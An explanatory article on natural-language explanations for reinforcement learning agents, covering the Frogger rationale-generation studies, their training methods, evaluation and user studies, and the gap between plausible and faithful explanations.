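# Natural-language explanations of reinforcement learning agents learned from human annotations

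## How an agent's actions are paired with human explanations

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Researchers have used it to build programs that play games, control robots and switch traffic lights. These programs rarely come with reasons for what they do, and the field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply them. Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Most of the explanations in that literature are heat maps laid over a game screen, decision trees, or charts of the rewards an agent expects, rather than free-form sentences. In a smaller line of work, people write or speak sentences that explain actions, and a neural network learns from those sentences to explain the agent's actions in the same way.

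### States, rewards and Q-values

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation, called the state s, and chooses an action a. After each action, the agent enters a new state and receives a reward, a number the designer has assigned to good and bad outcomes. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The goal of training is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time. Later rewards count for less because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

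A robot on a small grid receives a reward of +10 for reaching the goal square and −10 for falling down a flight of stairs. Either event ends the game, and all other moves earn 0. From its starting square, the robot can reach the goal in two moves by going up past the stairs, or in four by going down and around a wall. If it goes up, it slips and falls down the stairs on the first move with probability 0.2. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

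The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. For the robot the two values are

Q(up) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.2

Q(down) = 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29

An agent of this kind takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the robot goes down.

Nobody gives the robot these probabilities. In Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, it starts with rough estimates and corrects one of them after every move:

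Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for "up" is 7, α is 0.1, and the robot falls, for a reward of −10. A fall ends the game, so there is no future term, and the estimate drops to 7 + 0.1 × (−10 − 7) = 5.3. The update does not record that stairs were involved.

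### Why the highest Q-value does not satisfy a layperson

Someone who expected the robot to take the short route will ask why it went down. "The action had the highest Q value given this state", in the wording of *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017), would be a correct answer but close to useless, because a person who sees only Q-values cannot tell a short dangerous route from a long safe one. A safe route of seven moves would have a Q-value of 0.9⁶ × 10, about 5.3, nearly the same as the 5.2 for the route past the stairs.

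Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, also use the example of a robot near stairs. They point out that a user who learns about the stairs can block them off, but can do nothing with the fact that one number exceeds another. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, likewise object that single Q-values "give no insight into the cost/benefit factors" behind a choice. They keep the kinds of reward separate during training, so that each Q-value splits into parts. The robot's 5.2 for "up" would split into −2 from the stairs and +7.2 from the goal. In a study of 124 people who had never taken an AI course, participants who saw such parts as bars described how the agent worked significantly better than those who did not.

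Alabdulkarim and colleagues also tested how people respond to Q-values presented without further explanation. Their 81 participants watched an agent cross a grid and tried to predict its next route. One group then read the average Q-values of the two routes (in one example, 9.84 for up and 9.66 for down), another read a sentence about the dangers and goals along each route, a third saw a heat map, and a fourth got no explanation. Participants rated the Q-values 3.28 out of 5 for understandability and the sentences 4.38. The researchers classed the Q-values as "Not Useful" for 38% of the people who received them, but did not class the sentences that way for anyone. Of the people who read the sentences, 86% predicted the agent's route correctly in both scored rounds, compared with 67% of those who read the Q-values, but with only about twenty people in each group, the difference was not statistically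 significant.

A program, rather than human annotators, composed the sentences in that study, using extra networks that tracked how much each source of reward mattered in each state. The result is therefore evidence that laypeople want to hear about things on the board, but the study did not test whether other people's explanations are a good source of such sentences.

### The recipe

In 2017, Ehsan and colleagues proposed treating explanation as translation from an agent's states and actions into English. *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach in four steps to agents that play the arcade game Frogger, and makes more use of human speech.

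1. **Record states and actions.** People perform the agent's task, and a program saves each state and the action taken in it, in a form that a network can read, such as a string of symbols.
2. **Collect sentences.** In a think-aloud protocol, people voice their reasons while doing the task, or just after each step. Annotators can also watch a recording and write reasons for somebody else's actions. A sentence together with the state and action that it explains makes an action-explanation pair.
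3. **Train the explainer.** The explainer is the network that produces the sentence. It is often an encoder-decoder: the encoder turns the state and action into numbers, and the decoder turns those numbers into words, one after another. Many versions add attention, learned weights that set how much each part of the input counts for the next word.
4. **Run it on the agent.** The explainer receives the agent's current state and the action that the policy has chosen, and it produces a sentence.

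The sentences used in training explain what people did, and similar sentences later accompany the agent's actions. Ehsan and colleagues intend this, as they want an explanation "as if a human had performed the behavior".

The usual loss for such a network, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

L(θ) = − Σ log p(e | s, a; θ)

The sum Σ runs over all the collected pairs. In each pair, s is the recorded state, a is the action, and e is the sentence the person gave. θ denotes the explainer's adjustable weights, and p(e | s, a; θ) is the probability that the explainer assigns to that exact sentence given that state and action. A sentence with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, since log 1 is 0, while one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The decoder works word by word, so the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the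 words before it, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

Suppose three annotators see the same state and the same action, a move to the right. Two of them say "there was a car on my left". The third says "there is more room on the right". Let the explainer give the first sentence probability q and the second 1 − q. The three pairs contribute

−2 log q − log(1 − q)

The loss is 2.51 at q = 0.9 and 2.08 at q = 0.5. If the explainer were certain of the car (q = 1), the loss would be infinite, because the third annotator's sentence would have probability 0. The slope of the loss curve is zero where 2/q = 1/(1 − q), so the loss is lowest, at 1.91, when the explainer gives the car a probability of 2/3 and the extra room 1/3.

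These are the proportions in which the annotators gave their reasons. The 2/3 does not measure confidence that the car caused the agent's move. The formula contains neither the policy nor its Q-values, so if a different agent moved right in the same state for a different reason, the explainer would produce the same sentences with the same probabilities. The explainer learns how annotators talk about such moves. If the program always prints the most probable sentence, it will mention the car every time and never give the third annotator's reason.

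Real collections rarely contain the same state three times, so the explainer has to generalize from similar states. This works when the agent's state resembles ones that people have reached and explained. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) notes that a policy learned from examples may fail in situations the examples did not cover. There is no reason to expect an explainer to do better. An agent that plays differently from humans will reach states that no player has explained.

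### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing or fitting, and faithful if it names what determined the agent's choice. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give a standard statement of this distinction, which they credit to earlier writers. Their paper is about language-processing systems, but their example of a separate component that learns from human explanations to write its own applies directly here. Such a component is meant to produce plausible explanations, but they write that "there is no faithfulness guarantee".

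The explanation "There was a car on my left" is plausible whenever a car is there and moving away from it makes sense, but it is faithful only if the car affected the agent's choice. For a robot that picks the action with the highest Q-value, citing that value is an accurate, though limited, explanation, but it doesn't help most people understand the choice.

How much the difference matters depends on how people use the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. They argue that an explanation that is convincing but wrong about the program may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue in itself. Faithfulness is hard to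 establish. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still measure it with proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg would ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan and colleagues call their explanations rationales. A rationale justifies an action as a person would, without claiming to report how the agent decided. They defend this approach by arguing that people often lack conscious access to the causes of their own behaviour and make up a reason when asked, yet listeners still find the answer useful. They concede that a user who needs a deeper account may need other tools as well.

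The comparison with people is limited. A person's made-up reason is often a fair guess because the listener has similar fears and aims, and can check the reason against them. Ehsan and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning does not learn to play Frogger as humans do, so there is much less basis for such a guess about an agent. Milani and colleagues conclude that rationales of this kind may raise people's trust in an agent, but that this trust is unfounded if the rationales are not connected to the agent's decision process. Still, non-experts need explanations they can follow. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, even make presenting information in a way that laypeople understand part of their definition of interpretability.

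### Separate explainers and joint training

The method above does not change the agent. Its designers add the explainer as a second network after they finish training the policy, an approach that Puiutta and Veith call post-hoc. The explainer cannot make the agent play worse, because it never changes the policy's weights. It also works with almost any agent, since Ehsan and colleagues require only that the agent's states and actions be available in a form that the explainer can take as input.

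In joint training, the policy and the explainer learn together, with shared parts or a combined loss. If recorded actions are the teacher for the policy, a simple combined loss is

L = − Σ log π(a | s) − λ Σ log p(e | s, a)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action, and λ is a number that sets how much the sentences count against the actions. At λ = 0 the sentences have no influence on training. As λ grows, the shared layers change more to suit the sentences, and the policy may gain or lose by it. An agent that learns from reward would have a reinforcement learning loss in place of the first term.

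Shared layers can tie the explanation more closely to the action, because both are computed from the same internal description of the state. But the two may still depend on different parts of that description. A network could move right because of the free space there and produce its sentence from the car on the left, and the combined loss would be just as low. Jacovi and Goldberg say that claims of built-in explanations need checking like any other, and this should apply to joint training too. Puiutta and Veith call a model intrinsic if its designers keep it simple enough to understand, such as a small decision tree. A jointly trained network does not fit that description, because adding an explanation output leaves it as opaque as any other large network.

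### Agents that learn by copying

Some agents with learned explanations never learn from reward. They learn by behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded actions. Milani and colleagues describe imitation as a classification problem in which the state is the input and the expert's action is the label to predict. The first term of the combined loss above trains the policy to make this prediction. Self-driving controllers that copy human drivers learn this way, as do agents trained with Thought Cloning, which uses recorded actions together with the thoughts behind them.

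Systems with cloned policies belong with reward-trained ones here because both learn to explain actions in the same way. In both, the agent chooses a sequence of actions, people write explanations for recorded actions, and the explainer's loss doesn't include reward. It is equally uncertain in both whether an explanation matches the cause of the agent's choice.

If the same people supplied both the actions and the explanations, their reasons are somewhat more likely to hold for a policy cloned from those actions than for an agent that learned by maximizing reward. They may still not hold, and a cloned policy has no Q-values to compare them with. For example, a driver brakes for a red light and gives the light as the reason. If the car in front usually slows at the same moment, a policy that has learned to brake whenever that car slows will fit the recordings almost as well, and the explainer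 paired with it will still produce a sentence about the light.

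## Frogger: translating game states into a player's words

In the arcade game Frogger, a player steers a frog from the bottom of the screen to the top, across a road full of cars and trucks and then across a river by jumping from log to log. The frog can move in four directions or stay still. Most people can pick up the game quickly and find their own reasons for a move, but few know how a reinforcement learning agent comes to play it. Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, give this contrast as the reason for training such an agent on Frogger.

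Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and their colleagues built two explanation generators for Frogger, both separate from the policy. They trained the 2018 generator, described in *Rationalization*, on sentences that a program wrote using rules. For the 2019 generator, described in *Automated Rationale Generation*, they used sentences that players spoke.

### Twelve players and a hand-built grammar

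For the 2018 generator, Ehsan and colleagues recruited 12 people online, four from Asia, three from Europe and five from North America. Each played the same level while speaking their thoughts aloud, as if to another person. A transcription service turned the recordings into text. The players then went through their own transcripts, picked out the remarks they considered important, and matched them to moves and to stages of the game, such as the starting row or the road. This produced 225 pairs of actions and explanations.

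Generated sentences are hard to mark right or wrong by comparing them with players' unscripted remarks, because a sentence can fit a move without resembling anything a player said. The researchers wanted a known right answer for every state, so they sorted the players' remarks into groups and wrote a grammar from them, a set of rules for composing sentences. Each rule has a condition that a move must meet and a set of sentences for moves that meet it. For example, a rule might cover every move to the right away from a car and include the sentence "I moved right to avoid the car."

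The conditions refer to a triple (s₁, a, s₂), where s₁ is the state before the move, a is the action, and s₂ is the state after it. Each state consists of the frog's coordinates and the full grid of the map. The researchers used the grammar to generate a sentence for every possible triple on a map, then grouped the triples by rule. They set aside 20% of each group for testing and duplicated the rest until every rule had 1,000 training examples, so the network trained on rare reasons as often as common ones. To keep it from memorizing particular maps, they replaced a random 30% of the map rows in the training examples with a dummy value.

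The players' speech influenced the network only through these rules. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that the network's task can be seen as learning to reproduce the grammar.

### From map to sentence

The encoder reads the triple as a string of symbols, one at a time. In the 2018 generator, it is a two-layer long short-term memory network (LSTM). After each symbol, an LSTM updates a list of numbers (300 here) that summarizes the input so far, and learned gates control how much of the old summary it keeps. The decoder, a second LSTM, starts from the encoder's summary.

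A string that covers two full maps is long, and a single summary can easily lose one car. Attention lets the decoder go back to the input. For each word, the decoder compares its own current summary u with the encoder's summary hᵢ at every position i of the input. In the simplest version, the weights are

αᵢ = exp(u · hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u · hⱼ)

Suppose the input has only three symbols, and the comparison u · hᵢ is 2 for a car and 0 for each of two empty squares. The car then gets a weight of about 0.79 and each empty square about 0.11. The decoder uses an average of the hᵢ, weighted in these proportions, to help pick its next word, so the car contributes most to that average. A researcher can use the weights to see which parts of the map the explainer drew on for a word, but they contain no information about the policy.

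### What counted as a correct sentence

The researchers compared each generated sentence with every sentence the grammar can produce and found the closest one. They counted a hit if that closest sentence came from the same rule as the test example. When a sentence belonged to several rules, one matching rule was enough.

They measured closeness with BLEU, a standard score in machine translation that counts how many runs of one, two, three and four words a sentence shares with a reference. For two sentences of equal length, the usual form of BLEU is the fourth root of the product of the four proportions. Suppose the grammar contains "I moved right to avoid the car" and the network produces "I moved left to avoid the car". The two share 6 of 7 single words, 4 of 6 pairs, 2 of 5 triples and 1 of 4 runs of four, so that

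BLEU = (6/7 × 4/6 × 2/5 × 1/4)^¼ ≈ 0.49

The researchers counted a sentence as a miss if its best score was 0.7 or lower, so this one would fail unless the grammar held a closer match. If the network's only error had been writing "truck" instead of "car" at the end, the score would be 0.81, and the sentence could pass as one about a car. The cut-off screens out badly formed sentences but can miss a single wrong word.

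Ehsan and colleagues trained a separate network on each of three maps, where obstacles filled 25%, 50% or 75% of the space for cars and logs. They then tested every network on all three maps. The table gives the share of hits for each network and for a baseline that always used the most common rule on the map.

| | Tested on 25% map | Tested on 50% map | Tested on 75% map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 25% map | 0.777 | 0.124 | 0.159 |
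| Trained on 50% map | 0.453 | 0.687 | 0.674 |
| Trained on 75% map | 0.442 | 0.732 | 0.80 |
| Most common rule | 0.168 | 0.204 | 0.178 |

(The paper's own table labels the training and test maps the other way round, but its text describes the results in the direction shown here.)

Each network matched the right rule in about seven or eight cases out of ten on the map it had trained on. Always choosing the most common rule was right in about two out of ten, and a sentence picked at random from the grammar scored 0.00 on every map. The differences were statistically significant on all three maps.

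The networks did less well on maps they weren't trained on. The one trained on the sparsest map did worse on the two denser maps than the baseline, which ignores the game state. The researchers think its training data included too few obstacles for it to learn how people describe crowded states. The networks trained on the 50% and 75% maps did well on each other's maps, but those maps had turned out to be similar in density. The high scores therefore apply to new states on familiar kinds of map, and explanations for an agent on unfamiliar kinds could be worse than a fixed guess.

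All these figures measure agreement with the grammar. The test triples came from the list of possible moves on each map, not from games a trained agent had played, so the scores didn't depend on any agent's policy. A perfect 1.0 would have meant that the network had fully learned the researchers' rules for when a person would mention a car.

### Sixty players and a ten-second pause

Writing a grammar takes a lot of work, and every game would need a new one. In *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, an early account of the 2019 generator, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues give this effort as the reason for collecting sentences that could be used directly for training.

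The researchers built a version of Frogger that pauses after every move, turns on the player's microphone, and prompts the player to explain the move. The pause lasts ten seconds, but players can shorten or extend it. Software transcribes each explanation immediately, and the player can correct the text. After the game, players step through a replay of all their moves and can edit any explanation again. A tutorial beforehand teaches them this process. The researchers did no further cleaning.

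In a trial, 14 players often repeated a move and gave the same reason for it, so the researchers added a button that copies the last explanation to the new move. This makes the task somewhat less tedious, but a copied explanation is weaker evidence about the new move than about the original one. For example, a player who hops forward three times may have had a clear road on the first hop but had to consider a truck on the third.

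Ehsan and colleagues collected more than 2,000 pairs from 60 people in this way, nearly ten times as many as in 2018, and used them without an intermediate grammar. That is still little data for a network that has to learn English from these pairs alone. According to the early account, the decoder's vocabulary has 1,104 words, so there are fewer than two explanations per word. Because the data was limited, the researchers replaced the LSTMs with gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler design with fewer weights to train. Each network has a summary of 256 numbers and went through the training data 100 times.

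The players did not correct every error. One sentence that the finished generator produced for a move to the left includes the words "if the law goes to the right of the screen". The speech software had presumably transcribed "log" as "law", and the network learned the mistake.

The 2019 generator has no accuracy figure to compare with the table above. Without a grammar, there is no rule for deciding which explanation is correct, and Ehsan and Riedl describe its evaluation as entirely human-based.

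### The focused view and the complete view

The 2019 generator receives the board as a string of symbols, one for each type of object, followed by the frog's position, the last action and the number of lives left. The researchers trained it in two configurations, which differ mainly in how much of the board they include.

In the focused view, the input covers only a 7 × 7 window of squares around the frog. The researchers had found that a Q-learning agent played well with a window of limited size, and they gave the explainer the same one. In the complete view, the input covers the whole board, and they also replaced each square with a dummy value with a probability of 20%, so that the network would not rely on accidental patterns and would use every part of the screen. A difference between the sentences from the two views could therefore come from the added noise as well as from the extra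 squares.

The focused-view and complete-view generators explained the same move to the right differently. The focused-view explanation began "I had cars to the left and in front of me" and added that the frog had to go right to avoid them. The complete-view explanation began "I moved right to be more centered" and added that this left more time to react to a car from either side. A sensible player could have given either explanation, but the first is about an immediate danger and the second is about a good position on the road. The move was chosen in the same way in both cases. In the user studies, most people preferred the complete view.

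Ehsan and Riedl write that the focused view "accurately reflects what the agent is considering", while the complete view can use information the algorithm does not consider. This is partly right. An agent that receives only the window cannot have moved because of a log five squares away, so any sentence that gives such a log as the reason is false. The focused view makes this error less likely because its input excludes the log, but the error can still occur because the generator learned from players who could see the whole screen and sometimes had reasons outside the window. Even when an explanation mentions only things inside the window, the explanation is still a guess about which of them the agent used.

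Ehsan and Riedl also write that the 2018 generator had the 7 × 7 window, but the original paper describes a full map in every state, with rows blanked out across it. If the original paper is right, the 2018 generator too could use parts of the board that an agent with a small window never received.

### What "internal state" means here

Both papers describe the method as translating the agent's internal state and action into English, and Ehsan told Communications of the ACM that the source language is "the internal state of the AI agent". The inputs listed above are the board, the frog's position, the action and the number of lives, nearly all of which anyone watching the game can see. The term "internal state" could therefore mislead a reader into thinking that the network translates something like the agent's thoughts.

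In reinforcement learning, a state is a description of the situation. It is internal in the sense that the program stores it in its own format, which people cannot easily read. The translation turns this description into English but leaves out how the agent gets from it to a move.

With the agent in these studies, it is easy to say what is missing. In tabular Q-learning, the agent keeps a table with one row for each state it can tell apart and one Q-value in the row for each action. Suppose the row for the current window reads

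up 2.1, down 0.4, left 1.0, right 6.3, stay 1.5

The agent finds the row and moves right only because 6.3 is the largest number in it. The explainer receives the window and the word "right", but none of the five numbers. Its input would be the same if the row had 6.2 for "up" and 6.3 for "right", even though a good explanation might then mention that moving up was almost as attractive. Whether such numbers can be turned into useful sentences is a separate question. The Ms. Pac-Man system takes its labels from an agent's value estimates.

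The triple given to the 2018 generator includes s₂, the state after the move, whereas the agent had to choose its move from s₁ alone. Because the network's input includes where the frog landed, it can easily produce a sentence such as "I jumped because the log was about to arrive." A person who explains a move after seeing how it turned out has the same advantage, and may credit the decision with foresight that it did not involve.

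The generator can produce explanations without an agent. For the 2019 user studies, Ehsan and colleagues fed it moves made by human players. Joyce Chai, a computer scientist at Michigan State University who commented on the work for Communications of the ACM, said that the rationales are not meant to explain the agent's underlying decision process. The researchers do not claim otherwise, but they write that rationales "still provide insights about why an agent made a decision". When the moves come from human players, the insight can be no better than what a well-informed onlooker could offer after watching the same move.

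### How well players can report their own reasons

The players had access to their own thoughts, so their sentences might be faithful accounts of human decisions. The network, which has no such access, applies these accounts to a machine's decisions. Psychologists have long disagreed about how accurately people can explain their own decisions.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, hold that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices, and that when they explain what they did, they usually rely on a theory about what would be a plausible cause. In one experiment they review, people who were afraid of snakes watched slides of snakes and slides of the word "shock", which were followed by an electric shock, while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound was fake, and it sped up for the shock slides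 but not for the snakes. Afterwards these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sounds but knew they were not heartbeats. Yet their reported fear of snakes did not change. In most of the comparable studies that Nisbett and Wilson found, behaviour changed without a change in the feelings people reported.

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people's reports will still be accurate when the thing that influenced them is easy to notice and is also a plausible cause. A truck bearing down on the frog meets both conditions, so Frogger players are probably right much of the time when they say they moved to avoid a truck. They are probably less reliable about why they went left around it when going right would have worked as well.

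On this account, though, the player infers the reason much as an observer would, by asking what in the situation would make a person do that. The explainer learns only this inference, from a situation and an action to a likely reason. It can copy the inference well and still be wrong about the agent, because to the agent a truck is only one of the 49 symbols in the window.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, take a more favourable view of what people say about their thinking. They argue that people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, which briefly holds a few items. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head can mention the intermediate result 315. Someone who adds 3 and 4 has no steps to report, since the answer comes straight from long-term memory. Practice also leaves people with fewer steps to report, because steps that become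 automatic no longer pass through short-term memory.

On this theory, asking players for their reasons soon after a move is better than asking at the end of the game. In the 2019 procedure, players explained a single move within seconds of making it, when they should still have remembered some of what they attended to. The 2018 players spoke while they were playing, which should be better still. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who spoke during a decision generally gave more material, and more insight into its steps, than people who reported on it afterwards. But the 2018 researchers lost most of this advantage when they turned the remarks into a grammar.

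The wording of the request also matters. Ericsson and Simon distinguish thinking aloud, in which people voice what is on their minds, from explaining. To explain, people must go beyond what they attended to and find connections, and for many activities their reasons "may not be available directly or even at all". The 2019 game prompts players to explain their last move. Its designers call this a think-aloud protocol, but in Ericsson and Simon's terms it is a request for reasons after the fact. A player who hopped forward on reflex has no reason in short-term memory and will make one up from the board, which is still on the screen. Players can do this again during the final replay, when they know whether the frog survived.

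Asking players to explain their moves can also change how they play. Ericsson and Simon expect plain thinking aloud to slow people down a little without otherwise changing their thinking, but they do not expect this of explaining. A Frogger player who must justify every move has reason to choose moves that are easy to justify. The game also pauses while the player answers, which leaves time to plan between moves instead of reacting quickly. The explanations may describe this slower game fairly well, but they are less likely to describe how the same people play at full speed.

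The two accounts disagree about how much people can observe of their own thinking. Ericsson and Simon attribute inaccurate reports to questions about things that people never attended to, which they could answer only by inference. Nearly thirty years after Nisbett and Wilson's article, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called its legacy mixed because it was among the most cited works on consciousness but no experimental programme was continuing it. The disagreement makes little difference for the Frogger data, since both accounts predict that people who have to give a reason for a quick move will often infer one. The training sentences are therefore a mixture of memory and guesswork, and the network cannot distinguish the two from the sentences alone.

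### From "rationalization" to "rationale"

The researchers based their first paper on this feature of human speech. They called their sentences "rationalizations" rather than explanations because, in their usage, an explanation implies an accurate account of how a decision was made.

Ehsan and colleagues expected people without technical training to understand the sentences at once. They also thought people might trust an agent more, and work with it more willingly, if it communicated the way people do. A rationalization is also quick to produce, which they considered useful in critical situations that leave no time for a deeper analysis. I am less sure of this benefit if the listener has to act on the sentence, since there would be no time to check it either. They also warn that rationalizations could be harmful to someone trying to understand why an algorithm acts as it does, and they ask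 how inaccurate the sentences could become before people's trust declined.

By 2019 the researchers had changed the term from "rationalization" to "rationale generation", partly because "rationalization" can suggest making excuses, often for something controversial. They also wanted the new term to signal that the agency lies with the human who receives and interprets the sentence, rather than with the agent that produces it. The basic method stayed the same, and the sentences were no closer to the agent's decisions than before. The new term is kinder, but a layperson would have understood "rationalization" as a warning about that gap.

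### Beyond Frogger

Ehsan and colleagues name several limits of the 2019 system. A user cannot reject a rationale or ask for a different one. The method of collecting explanations also depends on a game with separate moves and natural pauses. A driver in traffic makes small adjustments constantly and cannot stop for ten seconds to explain each one. The researchers leave open how to collect explanations in such tasks without disturbing the people giving them.

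They also do not know how much data a larger task would need. The 60 players in the 2019 collection spent an average of 36 minutes each, including the tutorial and the review. That is 36 hours of work, or about one explanation a minute, for a game with a small board and a handful of possible moves.

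## How people judged and used the explanations

Ehsan and colleagues tested the Frogger explanations mainly by asking people about their satisfaction and confidence. People may like an explanation and feel that it answers their question, and they may trust the agent more because of it. But the explanation is useful only if it helps them do something new, such as predict the agent's next move or repair a fault. Measuring satisfaction does not show whether the trust is deserved or whether anybody can use the explanation. A later study of a kitchen robot tested usefulness.

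### Three robots with identical behaviour

For the 2018 user study, Ehsan and colleagues recruited 53 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants imagined that they had to stay inside a protective dome and would survive only if robots fetched them food. The robots' task was Frogger with new graphics.

Three robots made the same moves and differed only in how they explained them. The rationalizing robot gave reasons produced by the trained generator. The action-declaring robot announced its moves, as in "I will move right". The numerical robot displayed utility values, its estimates of how good each action was. Each participant watched three videos in which the robots succeeded and three in which they failed, then ranked the robots by how satisfying their explanations were.

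The rationalizing robot received the most first places, the action-declaring robot the most second places, and the numerical robot the most third places. The researchers used a Friedman test, which measures how far a set of rankings departs from what one would expect if people had no shared preference. For N people who rank k robots, with Rⱼ as the sum of the ranks that robot j received, the statistic is

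χ² = 12 / (N k (k + 1)) × Σ Rⱼ² − 3N (k + 1)

The Friedman statistic for the 53 people's rankings of the three robots was 45.481 (p < 0.001). It would have been 106 if everyone had given the same ranking. Dividing 45.481 by 106 gives 0.43, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), so people shared a clear preference but were far from unanimous. They ranked the rationalizing robot above the action-declaring robot (p = 0.0059) and the numerical robot (p < 0.001), and the action-declaring robot above the numerical one (p < 0.001).

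The robots moved identically, so the preference must have come from how they expressed themselves. But only one robot gave any reasons, so people had no others to compare them with. No robot explained the agent's actual choice in plain words, and none gave fluent reasons that the researchers knew to be false. The ranking therefore cannot show whether people cared about accuracy or could have recognized inaccurate reasons.

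The comments suggest that many people took the sentences to show what the robot was thinking. One participant wrote that they could "get into" the rationalizing robot's mind. Another said that it "felt like a friend rather than a robot", and a third found it fun and looked forward to its next remark. Those who preferred the action-declaring robot called it "nice and simple" or complained that the rationalizing robot "talks too much".

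### Five moves, each with three explanations

The first 2019 study was larger and used more specific questions. Ehsan and colleagues split 128 people into two equal groups and showed everyone five videos, each of a single move by the frog. Beside each video were three explanations: a random sentence from the players' recorded explanations, a sentence from the generator, and the recorded sentence that three researchers had agreed was best for that move. One group saw focused-view sentences, based on the window around the frog, and the other saw complete-view sentences, based on the whole board.

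Participants rated each explanation on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" for four statements:

- The explanation made them confident in the character's ability to do its task.
- It looked as if a human had made it.
- It adequately justified the action.
- It helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

Each person gave 60 ratings, for a total of 7,680. People rated the generated explanations significantly higher than the random ones on all four statements, and the best human explanations higher still. The researchers acknowledge that random sentences are a weak baseline. A random sentence may mention logs while the frog is on the road, so the higher ratings show that the generator produced sentences that fit the scene.

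The complete-view explanations came closer in ratings to the best human ones than the focused-view explanations did, partly because people rated the human explanations lower when they appeared next to complete-view ones. The researchers think participants compared the three explanations on the screen with one another. A rating of 4 therefore doesn't mean that an explanation would seem good on its own.

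Georgia Tech wrote in its 2019 news release that "Spectators watched the AI agent play the videogame Frogger", but according to the paper, human players made the moves. This makes the ratings for understanding hard to interpret. A participant who strongly agreed that an explanation helped them understand why "the agent" behaved as it did had watched a person's move, so at best they understood that person's choice. The study did not score the generated sentences against the player's own reason.

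The ratings are still good evidence of how people respond to sentences like these, but not that anyone understood a reinforcement learning agent. Ehsan told Georgia Tech that the project was more about understanding people's perceptions and preferences than building new technology.

### What raters looked for

Participants also had to explain their ratings in their own words. The researchers grouped these comments into five components, which they named contextual accuracy, intelligibility, awareness, relatability and strategic detail.

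Contextual accuracy means that an explanation correctly describes the relevant events on the board. It affected confidence, justification and understanding. One participant had "very low confidence" in some random and focused-view explanations because they "refer to an object not present" or get the order of events wrong. People also disliked irrelevant details and explanations that were "just stating the obvious".

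Intelligibility covers grammar and coherence. Incoherent sentences reduced people's confidence, but good grammar alone was not enough to make them confident. The effect of intelligibility on how human-like an explanation seemed depended on what people thought humans were like. Some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author, while others thought an error-free sentence must come from a person because a "computer just does not have the knowledge" to understand the situation.

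Awareness means that the explanation reflects an understanding of the game's rules and dangers. One person gained confidence from explanations that identified "upcoming dangers and what the best moves to make". Another wrote that the best explanations made them "believe in the character's ability to judge their surroundings".

Relatability is how closely an explanation resembles what the participant would think or say. An explanation seemed human if "it mirrored" the participant's own thoughts or expressed hope and doubt. Some participants judged whether an explanation helped them understand the move by asking, "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?"

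Strategic detail refers to foresight and planning. Participants were more confident when they saw "long-term planning and ability to analyze information" and less confident when the character seemed "short-sighted and unable to think ahead". Strategic detail had a mixed effect on human-likeness because some people associated careful planning with computers.

Participants could check only contextual accuracy on the screen, and they could check it only against the board, not against the agent's decision. They treated awareness and strategic detail as signs of the frog's ability, but these were features of the sentences. The generator had learned to produce such sentences from players who thought ahead and said so. Relatability could even count against a faithful explanation, because an agent's real reason for a move might be one that no person would have, and would then fail the test of "the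 same reasons I would give".

### Why people preferred the complete view

In the second 2019 study, 65 new participants compared the focused-view and complete-view explanations directly. They said which style made them more confident in the agent. They also said which style they would want from a companion robot if it made a mistake, and which they would want if it did something unexpected but not wrong.

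| | Preferred focused view | Preferred complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the agent | 15 | 48 |
| Robot that made a mistake | 17 | 46 |
| Robot that did something unexpected | 18 | 45 |

Participants chose the complete view significantly more often on each question (p < 0.001), although each row adds up to 63 rather than 65. They liked its detail and apparent foresight. One had more confidence in it "because it thinks about future steps". Another expected that knowing the agent's plans would let them "catch mistakes earlier". A third wanted to "fix a problem within that reasoning" after a failure. Some preferred the focused view because they thought errors would be easier to find one step at a time. Participants did not have to find or fix any errors in the study.

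One participant noticed that the complete-view explanations took "the entire picture" into account. Ehsan and colleagues present this as validation of their design, since the complete-view generator received the entire board. The comment shows that people can tell from the explanations how much information the generator had. However, participants attributed that information to the agent, and the Q-learning agent learned to play while seeing only a limited window of the board.

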